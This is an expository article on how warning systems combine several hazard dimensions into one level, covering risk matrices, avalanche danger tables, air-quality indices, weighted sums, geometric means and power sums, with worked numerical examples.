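In the Sydney matrix the severity categories are *nested*, which means that each contains the more severe ones. A day with 220 mm of rain counts as more than 100 mm, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. Many matrices use separate categories instead, so the same day would count only as "extreme". Taggart and Wilke show what can go wrong by comparing two forecasts:

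| Forecast | Separate: moderate, severe, extreme | Warning | Nested: over 100, 150, 200 mm | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9%, 9%, 9% | none | 27%, 18%, 9% | yellow |
| B | 11%, 0%, 0% | yellow | 11%, 0%, 0% | yellow |

With separate categories, forecast A produces no warning because each probability is just below 10%. But A has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, compared with 11% for forecast B, and a real chance of much heavier rain. Nesting adds up the probabilities from the most severe category downwards, so A's first two columns become "possible" and the service issues a yellow warning.

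Separate categories can even lower the warning when the forecast gets worse. Suppose the forecast is a 12% chance of moderate rain and nothing more severe, which gives a yellow warning. New data then shift a quarter of that chance to severe rain, so the probabilities become 9% and 3%. Both count as "unlikely", so the service withdraws the warning. With nested categories, the chance of more than 100 mm stays at 12% and the warning stays in place. More generally, moving probability from a lower amount of rain to a higher one never reduces a nested probability, so a monotone table can't give a lower level.

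Nesting removes the reversal between A and B but leaves them tied, although A is the worse forecast. Separating them would require narrower likelihood categories or more warning levels. The matrix also has an abrupt step. If a forecast gives the same probability for rain above 100 mm as for rain above 200 mm, raising that probability from 9% to 10% takes the warning from none straight to orange.

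The same framework can cover several hazards. In another example, a day counts as moderate or worse if hailstones reach 20 mm across, gusts reach 25 metres per second, or both. The paper's mathematical version mistakenly requires both conditions, which would leave out a day with large hailstones but little wind.

### Choosing the thresholds from the costs of errors

A designer still has to decide where "possible" begins. Taggart and Wilke tie this to the harm done by each kind of error. If a missed event costs *m* and a false alarm costs *f*, and the probability of the event is *p*, then staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *f*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

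$$p > \frac{f}{f + m}$$

The paper's example is an imaginary town on a river. Above 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and the residents consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so the probability threshold for a warning is 50%. Above 4 metres the primary school has to close, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 25%. Above 6 metres the water cuts off a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%. (One sentence in the paper prints 25% for this threshold, but the four-to-one ratio and the rest of the example give 20%.) The three thresholds trigger yellow, orange and red warnings respectively, and the service issues the highest that applies.

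This gives the cells a justification that most matrices lack. It only works if the residents can say how much worse one error is than another, but that seems easier for them than colouring a grid.

The level can also depend on how soon the event is due. Taggart and Wilke use a different matrix for each stage and allow only yellow warnings at the longest range. The Sydney forecast of "likely", "possible" and "possible" would give a yellow warning at long and middle range and an orange one at short range. This makes time another dimension of the table, so the level can rise as the storm approaches even if the probabilities don't change.

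### The UK Met Office matrix

Taggart and Wilke based their work on a matrix that Britain's Met Office pioneered more than a decade ago. The matrix has likelihood on one axis and the weather's impact on the other, so its columns describe disruption and danger instead of millimetres of rain. A red warning means danger to life and substantial disruption are very likely. The World Meteorological Organization has endorsed the approach, and weather services in Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados use similar matrices.

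In the published version, the forecaster ticks one cell, and its colour becomes the warning. Some cells in the bottom row are yellow, and an earlier description of the system defines the lowest likelihood as anything below 20%, with no lower limit. Taken literally, that would mean a permanent yellow warning. The impact categories also appear to be separate instead of nested, which would allow the mistake in forecast A.

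Taggart and Wilke add that the Met Office's system may differ less from theirs in practice than on paper. The Met Office doesn't issue permanent warnings, because its forecasters require some small likelihood before they warn. The software that suggests warnings to them also has a minimum probability and seems to use nested thresholds. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the published matrix, but it still matters for any agency that copies the matrix without the unwritten practices that make it work.

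### How forecasters built the European avalanche matrix

Avalanche danger has no unit, unlike rain, which has a measurable amount and a forecast probability. European forecasters have used a scale with five danger levels since 1993, from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The scale describes a typical situation for each level but leaves out many others. In 2003, forecasters in Bavaria drew up a table to cover the rest, but nobody recorded how they chose the level for each cell.

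Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, describe how the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS) built a new one. It has three inputs:

- *Snowpack stability* is how easily an avalanche starts at a given point. It is very poor if avalanches can start on their own, poor if a single skier can set one off, and fair if it typically takes something like explosives. If stability is good, the danger level is always 1.
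- *Frequency* is how common such points are: many, some, a few, or nearly none.
- *Avalanche size* is the largest size to expect, from 1 (unlikely to bury a person) to 5 (able to devastate the landscape).

Without good stability and "nearly none", the table has 45 cells (3 × 3 × 5). In spring 2022 the working group asked forecasters across Europe to assign a danger level to each cell without consulting one another. Forecasters could give two levels if they were undecided, with about two thirds of the weight on the first, and could leave a cell blank if the combination seemed implausible. The group received 60 responses. It added 14 from its own members and two sets of levels derived from Swiss data, for a total of 76 responses from 12 countries.

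Each cell contains the median of the forecasters' responses, followed in brackets by a second level if the middle half of the responses included one. The median suits this task because it depends only on the order of the levels. It also keeps the combined table monotone if every forecaster's own table is monotone and complete. On average, forecasters filled in 85% of the cells, so the medians in neighbouring cells can come from different groups of forecasters, and the combined table may not be monotone.

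The experts agreed only moderately. On average, 67% of the votes in a cell went to the chosen level. Agreement was almost total at the extremes. Level 5 got 99% of the votes when size-5 avalanches could start on their own in many places, and level 1 got 97% when small avalanches were hard to trigger and only a few places were unstable. In seven cells, the chosen level got 55% of the votes or less. Of the 45 cells, 27 got a second level.

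The tables also differed by country. The average Scottish table had five cells at level 5, while the average Norwegian and Swiss tables had two each. The survey therefore measures how forecasters use the scale rather than how dangerous the mountains are. It may be the best available basis for a common standard, but even a cell with 99% agreement could be wrong if every forecaster has learned the same convention.

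After three winters of trial use, the group removed the second level from four cells where forecasters almost always chose the same level. It also removed the colour from six cells that forecasters hardly ever used, because the group couldn't check those levels. About half the cells still have two levels. For example, when very poor stability occurs in some places and avalanches can reach size 3, the matrix shows 3 with a 4 in brackets. For that cell, 34% of the forecasters had preferred a level other than 3.

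A second level makes the table less tidy, but a single level in that cell would hide that a third of the experts disagreed with it. The public still gets only one level, so the forecaster on duty has to choose between the two each time.

Müller and colleagues give an example with 40 centimetres of new snow and strong wind:

| Avalanche problem | Stability | Frequency | Size | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
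| Loose new snow | very poor | many | 1 | 2 (3) |
| Slabs of new snow | poor | many | 2 | 3 |
| Slabs formed by wind | very poor | some | 2 or 3 | 3, or 3 (4) |

The result is level 3, although the forecaster could justify a 4 if large avalanches seem likely. EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) tells forecasters to assess each avalanche problem separately and generally publish the highest level. But if two problems together create many more places where an avalanche could start, the level may be higher than for either problem alone. The table accounts for interactions among its three inputs, but forecasters have to judge interactions between problems themselves.

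### The car industry's action priority table

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, and the German carmakers' association VDA published a joint handbook on failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of calculating a risk priority number, they look up an *action priority* of high, medium or low in a table. For a high priority, the team must either improve its controls or document why the existing ones are enough. It should do so for a medium priority and may do so for a low one.

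This is the part of the table for the most severe failures, those with a severity of 9 or 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | high | high | high | high |
| 4–5 | high | high | high | medium |
| 2–3 | high | medium | low | low |
| 1 | low | low | low | low |

The failure rated (10, 9, 1), which required no action under a threshold of 100, now has a high priority, because good detection no longer offsets the ratings of a severe failure that happens often.

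The table changes which severe failures get a high priority, as well as how many. At severity 10, there are 100 combinations of occurrence and detection. A threshold of 100 on the old number flags 73 of them, and the table gives 76 a high priority. The threshold misses seven of those 76, all with a detection rating of 1 or 2, and flags four others that the table gives a medium or low priority.

The larger change is for moderate failures. At severity 5, the threshold flags 54 combinations, while the table gives only 18 a high priority. A moderate failure rated (6, 7, 10) has a product of 420 but gets a medium priority, while a dangerous one rated (9, 4, 2) has a product of 72 and gets a high priority. A team working down from the highest product would have reached the moderate failure long before the dangerous one.

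The table is monotone, but it has high cells directly above low ones, which Cox's conditions forbid. A failure rated (10, 2, 10) has a high priority, and lowering its occurrence rating from 2 to 1 makes the priority low, even though nobody could detect the failure in time. The handbook reserves an occurrence rating of 1 for failures that preventive measures have made impossible, so the drop is reasonable if the rating is correct, but a mistaken 1 would give a potentially lethal failure a low priority.

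## Adding and averaging with weights

A weighted sum needs only one weight per dimension, whereas a lookup table needs a decision for every cell. A weighted sum is therefore almost as easy to build for six dimensions as for two. The hard part is finding the right weights. Canadian health researchers estimated theirs from death records, while many designers of composite indices choose weights by judgement.

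### When harms add up

Adding is right when the dimensions cause the same kind of harm and each adds to the harm from the others. Suppose today's ozone raises a city's death rate by 3% and today's nitrogen dioxide raises it by 2%. If neither pollutant changes the effect of the other, together they raise it by about 5%. Counting only the worse pollutant would leave out two fifths of the extra deaths.

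Situation B, with three scores of 70, may then be worse than situation A. Sounding the alarm for B because of the sum is a mistake only if hazards that score below the alarm line do too little harm to matter, even together. For most air pollutants, researchers have found no level below which health effects stop, according to *Improving the Canadian Air Quality Index (AQI) Formulation* (Economou, 2007).

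Adding dimensions also requires converting them to a common unit. If every dimension causes deaths, the designer can count deaths. But combining a flood that ruins houses with a heatwave that kills people requires putting a monetary value on a life, as FEMA does.

### How Canada's health index works

Canada's old index reported the worst pollutant, as the American one still does. Economou cites a finding by Toronto's public health department that more than 92% of the city's premature deaths and hospital admissions from air pollution occurred while the index read "good" or "very good". The finding shows that people were wrong to take "very good" to mean harmless. It is weaker evidence against the index itself, because if most hours are rated good and no level of pollution is safe, most of the harm will occur in those hours under any index.

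Canada began using the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) in June 2007, and every province except Québec now uses it, according to the Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*. Taylor (2018), in *The Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) and the AQHI-Plus*, gives the formula:

$$\text{AQHI} = \frac{10}{10.4} \times 100 \times \left[(e^{0.000871\,N} - 1) + (e^{0.000537\,O} - 1) + (e^{0.000487\,P} - 1)\right]$$

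*N* and *O* are nitrogen dioxide and ozone in parts per billion (ppb), and *P* is PM2.5 in µg/m³. All three are averages over the last three hours.

The three small coefficients come from *time-series* studies, which compare a city's daily deaths with its pollution levels at the time. Such a study compares a population with itself, so smoking and poverty, which hardly change from day to day, can't distort the result much. Researchers assume that a concentration *x* multiplies the expected number of deaths by e^(β*x*), and choose the β that best fits the records. Each bracket in the formula is therefore the proportional increase in deaths that one pollutant causes, compared with air free of it. Taylor says the data came from 10 large cities, while Public Health Ontario's *Review of Air Quality Index and Air Quality Health Index* refers to 12.

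Stieb and colleagues, who set out the method in 2008, used the 10.4 to fit the result to a scale of 10. That figure is the highest percentage total in their reference data for 1998 to 2000.

Suppose nitrogen dioxide is at 30 ppb, ozone at 60 ppb and PM2.5 at 20 µg/m³. The extra deaths are 2.65%, 3.27% and 0.98%, which add up to 6.90%. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 10.4 gives 6.6, which rounds to 7, the bottom of the "High" range. None of the three pollutants alone would take the index above 3, which is "Low". If the same readings lasted all day, the American index would be 71, "Moderate", because it would count only the PM2.5.

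Strictly, if each pollutant multiplies the death rate, the three multipliers should be multiplied together. That would give 7.05% instead of 6.90%, and the index would still be 7. Adding is a good approximation when every risk is small.

### Weak points of the estimate

The formula depends on the assumption that the effects are additive, which Stieb and colleagues weakened somewhat by taking each coefficient from a single-pollutant model. Traffic produces both nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, so a model that includes only nitrogen dioxide will attribute to it some deaths that the particles caused. Adding the separate estimates can then count those deaths twice. The researchers had no gold standard to check against, so they tried many combinations of pollutants and models. In all of them, the day's highest value was usually 3 or 4 and reached 7 on fewer than 10% of days. This shows that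 the general pattern is stable, but not that any particular set of coefficients is right.

The index covers only the risk from exposure over hours or days, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Air Quality Health Index Forecasts*, so it also leaves out the harm from years of exposure.

Canada and the United States also combine readings from monitoring stations differently. For most communities, Canada averages the local readings, on the grounds that people move around during the day. This average is closer to the exposure of someone who crosses the city. The United States uses the highest reading, which protects someone who stays in the most polluted neighbourhood.

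### The wildfire correction

People in small towns in British Columbia complained that the index stayed too low when smoke filled the air. Taylor, a meteorologist for the province, explains that the weight for PM2.5 came from large cities and was not designed for smoke.

On a smoky day with PM2.5 at 80 µg/m³, nitrogen dioxide at 5 ppb and ozone at 20 ppb, the formula gives 5, or "Moderate". PM2.5 alone would have to reach about 134 µg/m³ to produce a 7. The result is low because the PM2.5 term itself is too small. The clean dimensions didn't eclipse it, since a sum can't fall below its largest term.

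In 2018 the province introduced a second index for the fire season, calculated by dividing the last hour's PM2.5 by 10 and rounding up. The province publishes the higher of the two indexes. Under this rule the smoky day gets an 8, and officials advise people at risk to reduce or reschedule strenuous outdoor activity.

This design takes the higher of a sum and a single dimension. It keeps the sum for ordinary city air, where the evidence for adding is best, and still lets heavy smoke set the level alone. The Government of Canada now describes the adjustment slightly differently, saying it uses only PM2.5 during smoke events. Taken literally, that would be worse, because light smoke could lower the published level. With light smoke at 30 µg/m³, nitrogen dioxide at 30 ppb and ozone at 60 ppb, the smoke formula gives 3 and the ordinary one gives 7. Publishing the higher of the two avoids that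 drop.

### Hong Kong's version

Hong Kong adapted the Canadian method with its own data and used hospital admissions instead of deaths. According to aqicn.info, a website that collects air-quality readings, Hong Kong's index adds the extra risks from nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, ozone, and either PM2.5 or PM10, whichever risk is larger. This avoids counting the fine particles twice. Taking the maximum within each group of overlapping dimensions and then adding the groups together is a simple method that would work for other hazards too.

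Missing data is also a problem for a sum, because leaving out a term makes the air look cleaner than it is. Hong Kong fills a one-hour gap with the average of the previous two hours and publishes nothing if the gap is longer.

The website compared Hong Kong's index with the American one over 15 days at a station in Shanghai. Hong Kong's index was relatively high when ozone and particles were both up, and relatively low when only PM2.5 was. This would be expected, since Hong Kong's index is a sum and the American one is a maximum, but 15 days of data from one station can't show which index matched people's health better.

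### Weights chosen by judgement

Without records of harm, designers usually ask experts how important each dimension is. In one common method, an expert gets 100 tokens and divides them among the dimensions. The designer then uses the shares as weights in an average.

Unequal weights make eclipsing worse for the dimensions with smaller weights. Suppose wind has a weight of 0.5, surge 0.3 and rain 0.2, and the alarm line is at 100. If the other two scores are 10, wind must reach 190 to bring the average to the line, while rain must reach 460. The experts may have given rain a low weight because heavy rain is rare, but when it occurs, a rain score of 300 produces an average of only 68.

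The word "important" is also ambiguous when experts allocate tokens. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much one score must rise to offset a fall in the other. With weights of 0.5 for wind and 0.2 for rain, a rise of 2 points in wind offsets a fall of 5 points in rain. An expert who gives wind 50 tokens because it is the more familiar danger has probably not considered that trade-off.

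### Weights and actual influence

A dimension's weight doesn't determine how much it influences the ranking. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measured each dimension's influence in six published indices as the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if that dimension stayed fixed. If the index is linearly related to the dimension, this fraction is the square of their correlation.

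They illustrate the problem with a university dean who averages three scores with equal weights: publications, teaching, and administrative work. In the first version, the scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 across staff members, against 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the average, and teaching and administration for 1.6% each, so the staff who publish most will nearly always rank highest.

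Even if the dean rescales the scores so that all three vary equally, their influence can still differ. If teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7, people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, so the two scores reinforce each other. Each then has an influence of 66%, while publications have 23%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because correlated scores share some of their influence.) A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, although the formula gives them equal weight.

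In published indices too, a component's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. The 2009 Human Development Index, a UN ranking of countries, gave life expectancy a weight of one third and enrolment in education a weight of one ninth, but their influence was almost the same, at 80% and 81%. All four of its components rise and fall together so closely that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights of two sevenths, but one had an influence of 67% and the other 9%, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated.

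Changing the weights often can't solve this. For the Sustainable Society Index, matching each component's influence to its intended importance would have required weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for those two components. For four other indices, it would have required some negative weights. A negative weight in a warning system would lower the alert level when a hazard got worse, so the rule would no longer be monotone.

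How much this mismatch matters for warnings depends on what the weights are for. A tsunami score might be zero on all but a few days in a century, so it would explain almost none of the variation in a daily index. That is fine as long as the index jumps on the day of the tsunami. If the weights come from measured harm, as in Canada, a designer has no reason to adjust them until every dimension has equal influence. The mismatch is a much better criticism of an index whose publisher presents the weights as the importance of each dimension. Comparing weights with influence also helps a designer check whether a dimension they care about can move the level at all.

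### The geometric mean in the INFORM index

The INFORM Risk Index rates 191 countries from 0 to 10 for their risk of humanitarian crises. It combines three dimensions using the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. A high score on one dimension therefore makes up less for a low score on another than it would in an ordinary average. If a country scores 5 for vulnerability and 1 for lack of coping capacity, meaning its government copes well, a hazard score of 9 would bring its ordinary average up to 5. Reaching 5 with the geometric mean would take a hazard score of 25, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10.

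A low score pulls down a geometric mean more than it pulls down an ordinary average. A country with scores of 9, 9 and 1 has an average of 6.3 but a geometric mean of 4.3, which puts it below a country with three scores of 5. The geometric mean penalises unbalanced results when high scores are good, which is why statisticians often recommend it. In a risk index high scores are bad, so it makes the unbalanced country look safer.

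This suits the three dimensions, which are factors of one risk, but it would be wrong for parallel hazards such as war and earthquakes, which INFORM combines at a lower level. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) explains that the developers therefore reverse the hazard scores before taking their geometric mean and reverse the result afterwards. They also add 1 to avoid zeros. Scores of 9 and 1 then become 2 and 10, whose geometric mean is about 4.5, and reversing that gives about 6.5. This is closer to the worst hazard's score than the ordinary average of 5 or the plain geometric mean of 3, but still well below 9.

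The audit found the same gap between weight and influence as in the other indices. Human and natural hazards have equal weights, but their combined score reflects 86% of the variation in human hazards and only 45% of the variation in natural ones. Natural hazards rarely coincide (a landlocked country has no coastal floods), so combining seven of them produces few high scores. Japan's natural-hazard score is the highest of any country but is only 8.3, even though four of its seven components are above 9. The auditors suggest counting only each country's three worst natural hazards, which would bring the rule closer to taking the maximum.

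Japan's overall risk is 2.3, or "Low", because its people are less vulnerable and its institutions are strong. An aid agency can reasonably use this score to judge which countries a disaster might overwhelm, but someone who wants to know where earthquakes are likely should look at the components.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek also recalculated the index 5,000 times with different weights, different ways of filling in missing data and a smaller constant in place of the 1. Only 17 countries fell most often into a risk category other than their published one. This is good evidence that small changes in the weights don't matter much. It doesn't show whether the choice of rule matters, because every version used a geometric mean.

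### From the sum to the maximum

A sum is too sensitive to many small scores, and a maximum ignores all but one. There is a whole family of rules between them. The designer raises each score to a power *p*, adds the results and takes the *p*-th root:

$$I = \left(s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \cdots + s_n^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the plain sum. As *p* grows, the largest score counts for more and more, and the result approaches the maximum. These are the results for the running example:

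| *p* | A (120, 10, 10) | B (70, 70, 70) | C (120, 120, 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 140 | 210 | 360 |
| 2 | 120.8 | 121.2 | 208 |
| 3 | 120 | 101 | 173 |
| 5 | 120 | 87 | 149 |
| 10 | 120 | 78 | 134 |
| Maximum | 120 | 70 | 120 |

With *p* = 5, A is over the alarm line of 100 and B is under it, so the rule produces neither eclipsing nor ambiguity in these situations. It also separates C from A, which the maximum can't do. With *p* = 2, B rises to 121, which sets off a false alarm and puts B slightly above A.

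The power sum also addresses two other complaints. Eleven harmless scores of 10 add up to 110 under the plain sum, but only 16 under the power sum with *p* = 5. The maximum ranked the policy with one pollutant at 301 and four at 25 as worse than the one with five pollutants at 300. The power sum reverses that ranking, giving them scores of 301 and 414 respectively.

A power sum with *p* of 1 or more never eclipses, because it can't fall below the largest score. But no finite value of *p* removes ambiguity completely. If *n* dimensions all score *s*, the result is *s* × *n*^(1/*p*). With *p* = 5, false alarms begin when all the scores pass about 80 for three dimensions, or just under 70 for six. A designer who adds dimensions to an existing system should therefore recheck *p*.

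Dividing by *n* before taking the root gives a *power mean*, which lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. Like any average, it can still eclipse a high value. For example, with *p* = 5, the power mean of A is 96, just under the line. The root mean square used in the Bangladeshi groundwater study is the power mean with *p* = 2.

### Swamee and Tyagi, and the Athens index

Swamee and Tyagi proposed a rule of this kind for air pollution in 1999. They objected that the plain sum and the power sum with *p* = 2 raise unnecessary alarms. They also rejected the maximum as a management tool, because it doesn't respond to changes in pollutants other than the highest one.

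They presented their function as free of both eclipsing and ambiguity. Its parameter is usually quoted as 0.4, which must be the inverse of the exponent, because an exponent of 0.4 would raise B to 1,091. An exponent of 2.5 gives 109, which is still a false alarm, so the function reduces ambiguity compared with *p* = 2 but doesn't eliminate it.

In 2007 Kyrkilis and colleagues used a power sum to combine five pollutants in Athens, based on European standards and hourly readings from four monitoring stations between 1983 and 1999. They compared the results with an American-style maximum adjusted for Europe, and concluded that their index estimated people's exposure better because it counts every pollutant. This reason describes how the formula works more than it tests the formula's accuracy. A power sum is always at least as high as the maximum of the same scores, so a higher reading can't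 show which index better reflects the harm.

### How to justify a value of *p*

One justification for the power sum assumes that the harm from each dimension is proportional to *s*^*p* and that the harms add up. The power sum is then the score that a single dimension would need to cause the same total harm. Under this assumption, *p* = 5 means that doubling a score multiplies the harm by 32.

Canada's mortality data don't support anything so steep. Doubling nitrogen dioxide from 30 to 60 ppb about doubles the extra deaths, from 2.65% to 5.36%, so *p* is close to 1 when the scores are concentrations. It can differ when the scores are sub-indices. On the American scale, going from 50 to 100 takes 3.9 times as much PM2.5 but only 1.3 times as much ozone. If harm is proportional to concentration, *p* is about 2 over that range for PM2.5 and 0.4 for ozone. No single value fits both, so a designer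 with good data on harm should add the estimated harms, as Canada does, instead of looking for the best *p*.

The other approach is to ask emergency managers how high one dimension alone would have to go to need the same response as all three at 120. If they say 150, *p* is about 4.9. The designer can then test this value on a different case. With *p* rounded to 5, two dimensions at 120 should need the same response as one at 138. If the managers think 138 is far too low or too high, no value of *p* describes their judgement, and a lookup table may suit them better.

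This seems the more honest basis for *p* = 5, since it makes clear that the number is a judgement about responses. If every value from 4 to 8 gives the same alert levels on past events, the exact choice hardly matters. If the levels differ, the managers should look at the events where that happens.

A single *p* also treats every pair of dimensions alike, although surge and rain may worsen each other while wind and rain don't. *RiskRank* (Mezei and Sarlin, 2016) bases its measure of financial risk on the *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that can give a weight to every group of dimensions as well as to each one. It can therefore give surge and rain together more weight than the sum of their separate weights. But three dimensions need six weights and six dimensions need 62, so choosing them soon takes as much work as filling in a lookup table.

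## Showing which dimension set the level

A town under a category 5 hurricane alert needs sandbags if the danger is rain and window boards if it is wind. Residents can't tell from the category alone which danger they face, and how easily they can find out depends partly on the rule used to combine the hazards into one category.

Taking the maximum makes it easiest to show which dimension set the level, because the level is the sub-index of a single dimension and the agency only has to name that dimension. If the index is 120 because of ozone, readers also know that no other pollutant is above 120, though one could be at 119. If two dimensions tie, the agency should name both, because lowering only one would not lower the level. It should also name both in a near tie, because their order can depend on the interpolation method, as it did in the earlier example where ozone scored 115 and PM2.5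 scored 114.

### Splitting a sum

A sum splits into its terms. The table does this for Canada's health index on the day that scored a 7, and compares it with an invented, more ordinary day:

| Pollutant | Reading | Points | Ordinary reading | Points | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 60 ppb | 3.15 | 50 ppb | 2.62 | 0.53 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 30 ppb | 2.55 | 12 ppb | 1.01 | 1.54 |
| PM2.5 | 20 µg/m³ | 0.94 | 15 µg/m³ | 0.70 | 0.24 |

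The points add up to 6.64 on the first day and 4.33 on the ordinary one. Ozone contributes the largest share of the first day's total, 47%, but nitrogen dioxide accounts for two thirds of the rise over the ordinary day. Someone with asthma probably cares about the total, while an official who wants to know what changed should look at the rise. An agency that publishes contributions therefore has to state what it is comparing the day with.

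Naming ozone alone would be misleading here. If any one of the three pollutants were removed, the index would round to 6 or less, so all three were needed to reach "High".

A power sum splits in the same way once each score is raised to the power *p*. With *p* = 5, scores of 120 and 100 contribute 71% and 29% of the sum. Some rules, such as the Choquet integral, add extra points when two hazards occur together. The points added for surge and rain come from their combination, so any division of them between the two hazards is a convention.

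### Splitting a product

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a product can be split too, provided there is something to compare it with. Suppose one county has an expected flood loss of $1 million a year and its neighbour has one of $100,000, both calculated as FEMA does it:

| Factor | County | Neighbour | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
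| Value of buildings exposed | $2 billion | $500 million | 4 | 0.602 |
| Floods per year | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.097 |
| Share destroyed per flood | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.301 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 | 1.000 |

Building value explains 60% of the difference between the counties, damage per flood 30% and flood frequency 10%. These shares are the same for any base of logarithm. If a factor is lower in the county than in its neighbour, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100%.

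Without the neighbour, the split would depend on the units. The logarithm of the buildings' value is 9.3 in dollars and 3.3 in millions of dollars. With the value in millions, the logarithms of the three factors add up to exactly zero, so no factor has a meaningful share.

A geometric mean gives the same shares as a product, because it only divides every logarithm by the number of factors. The method doesn't work for risk priority numbers, because their factors are ordinal ratings, and renumbering the steps of an ordinal rating changes its ratios.

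### Publishing the cell of a lookup table

A lookup table assigns a level to each combination of dimensions, so it has no terms to split, and often no single dimension sets the level. The agency therefore has to publish the cell it chose. According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, many yellow warnings are for weather that will probably cause moderate disruption, while others are for weather that probably won't cause trouble but could be much worse. For this reason, the guide advises people to check which box of the matrix the forecaster has ticked. In October 2026 the Met Office changed the matrix so that weather warnings and official flood guidance use the same one.

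The ticked box shows the likelihood and impact, but not always which hazard is responsible. The Met Office issues "dual warnings" for combinations such as wind and rain, with one tick and one colour based on their joint effect. A reader can't tell from the tick how much of the danger comes from each hazard.

People respond to the matrix cell when they see it. For *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment with 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and Humber. Some saw only the colour of a wind warning, some also read a description of its likelihood and impact, and some got both the description and the matrix. Participants who got the extra information saw two different amber warnings, one for a likely storm of moderate impact and one for an unlikely storm of high impact.

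Participants gave the unlikely storm lower ratings for likelihood, severity, concern, trust in the warning and intention to protect themselves. Rating it as less severe was a mistake, because its description gave it the higher impact, though doing less about an unlikely storm can be reasonable. An agency that publishes the matrix cell should probably also say what to do if the unlikely storm arrives, because otherwise the detail may weaken the response to the most destructive weather.

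Most people may never see the cell. The matrix is on the Met Office's website, but Taylor and colleagues note that news media and the Met Office's app typically show only the colour.

### What air-quality and avalanche services publish

Federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, require agencies' daily reports to include the index, its category and the "main pollutant", which has the highest sub-index and so sets the level. If the index is above 100, the report must also name the groups sensitive to that pollutant.

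Agencies don't have to name any pollutant other than the one that set the index, even if others are above 100. The regulation's model report is a single sentence that gives the index and category and ends "due to ozone". It omits PM10, which scores 128 in the example the report is based on. Requiring agencies to list every pollutant above 100 would fix this and add only a few words. The rules also don't cover ties between pollutants.

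EPA's *About Air Data Reports* explains that the agency's yearly tables count the days each pollutant was the main one in each county. The counts help spot a change from an ozone problem to smoke, but a pollutant that came second every day with an AQI value of 140 would have a count of zero. A blank means that nobody measured the pollutant, though readers can easily mistake it for a sign of clean air.

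European avalanche services publish a cause of the danger alongside the danger level. Bulletins from all members of the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS) follow its *Information Pyramid*, which puts the danger level first, then the places where avalanches are likely, and then the *avalanche problem*, such as wind slab (a layer of snow packed by the wind) or a persistent weak layer. EAWS's *Avalanche problems* (2022) defines five types of problem and gives travel advice for each.

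Unlike the main pollutant, the avalanche problem isn't an input to the rule that sets the level. The matrix derives the danger level from stability, frequency and size. Naming the worst of these in a bulletin would be less useful to a skier, because "size 3" gives little idea of which slopes to avoid, whereas each type of avalanche problem has a typical location and trigger. The best label for the public may therefore be a cause that people can act on, even if the rule doesn't use it.

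### Leaving the dimensions separate

An agency can also keep the ratings for each dimension separate. The best-known example is the *hazard diamond* on buildings and tanks that contain chemicals, defined in standard 704 of the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). It consists of four small diamonds. The blue one rates danger to health from 0 to 4, the red one rates flammability and the yellow one instability on the same scale, and the white one shows special hazards. According to UMass Boston, its uses include deciding whether to evacuate or start fighting the fire, and choosing tactics and protective equipment.

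These decisions depend on different ratings. A firefighter who saw only a combined 4 wouldn't know whether to worry about breathing the chemical or about an explosion.

Even this display combines ratings when a room holds several chemicals. According to *704 Marking System*, from Missouri's State Emergency Management Agency (SEMA), a shared sign should show the greatest hazard in each category, unless the worst chemical is present in such a small amount that its rating would mislead. This rule takes the maximum across chemicals separately for each category, so if one chemical is rated 4 for health and 0 for flammability, and another the reverse, the sign shows two 4s although neither chemical has both dangers.

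Separate ratings leave readers to weigh the hazards themselves. Three ratings from 0 to 4 give 125 combinations, and the sign doesn't show whether a building rated (4, 1, 0) is more dangerous overall than one rated (2, 3, 2). Trained firefighters can work with that, but a member of the public deciding whether to leave home may not be able to. Readers can also misread the numbers. The University of San Francisco's *NFPA Hazard Diamond* warns against confusing them with the hazard categories of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, which run in the opposite direction, with 1 as the most severe.

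Food labels give an idea of how much harder it is to judge overall quality from separate ratings than from a single grade. *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers* describes an experiment in which 12,391 people in 12 countries ranked three products by nutritional quality before and after seeing a label. Nutri-Score gives each product one letter, while "multiple traffic lights" give separate colours for nutrients such as fat, sugar and salt. Compared with a label that lists nutrient amounts, Nutri-Score multiplied the odds of a better ranking by 3.23 and the traffic lights by 1.68.

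The task favoured the single letter because people had to rank products overall rather than, say, identify which one to avoid on a low-salt diet. People also don't necessarily prefer the label that helps them most with such a task. In *Consumers' Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019), 12,015 people rated the labels, and the traffic lights came out most favourably.

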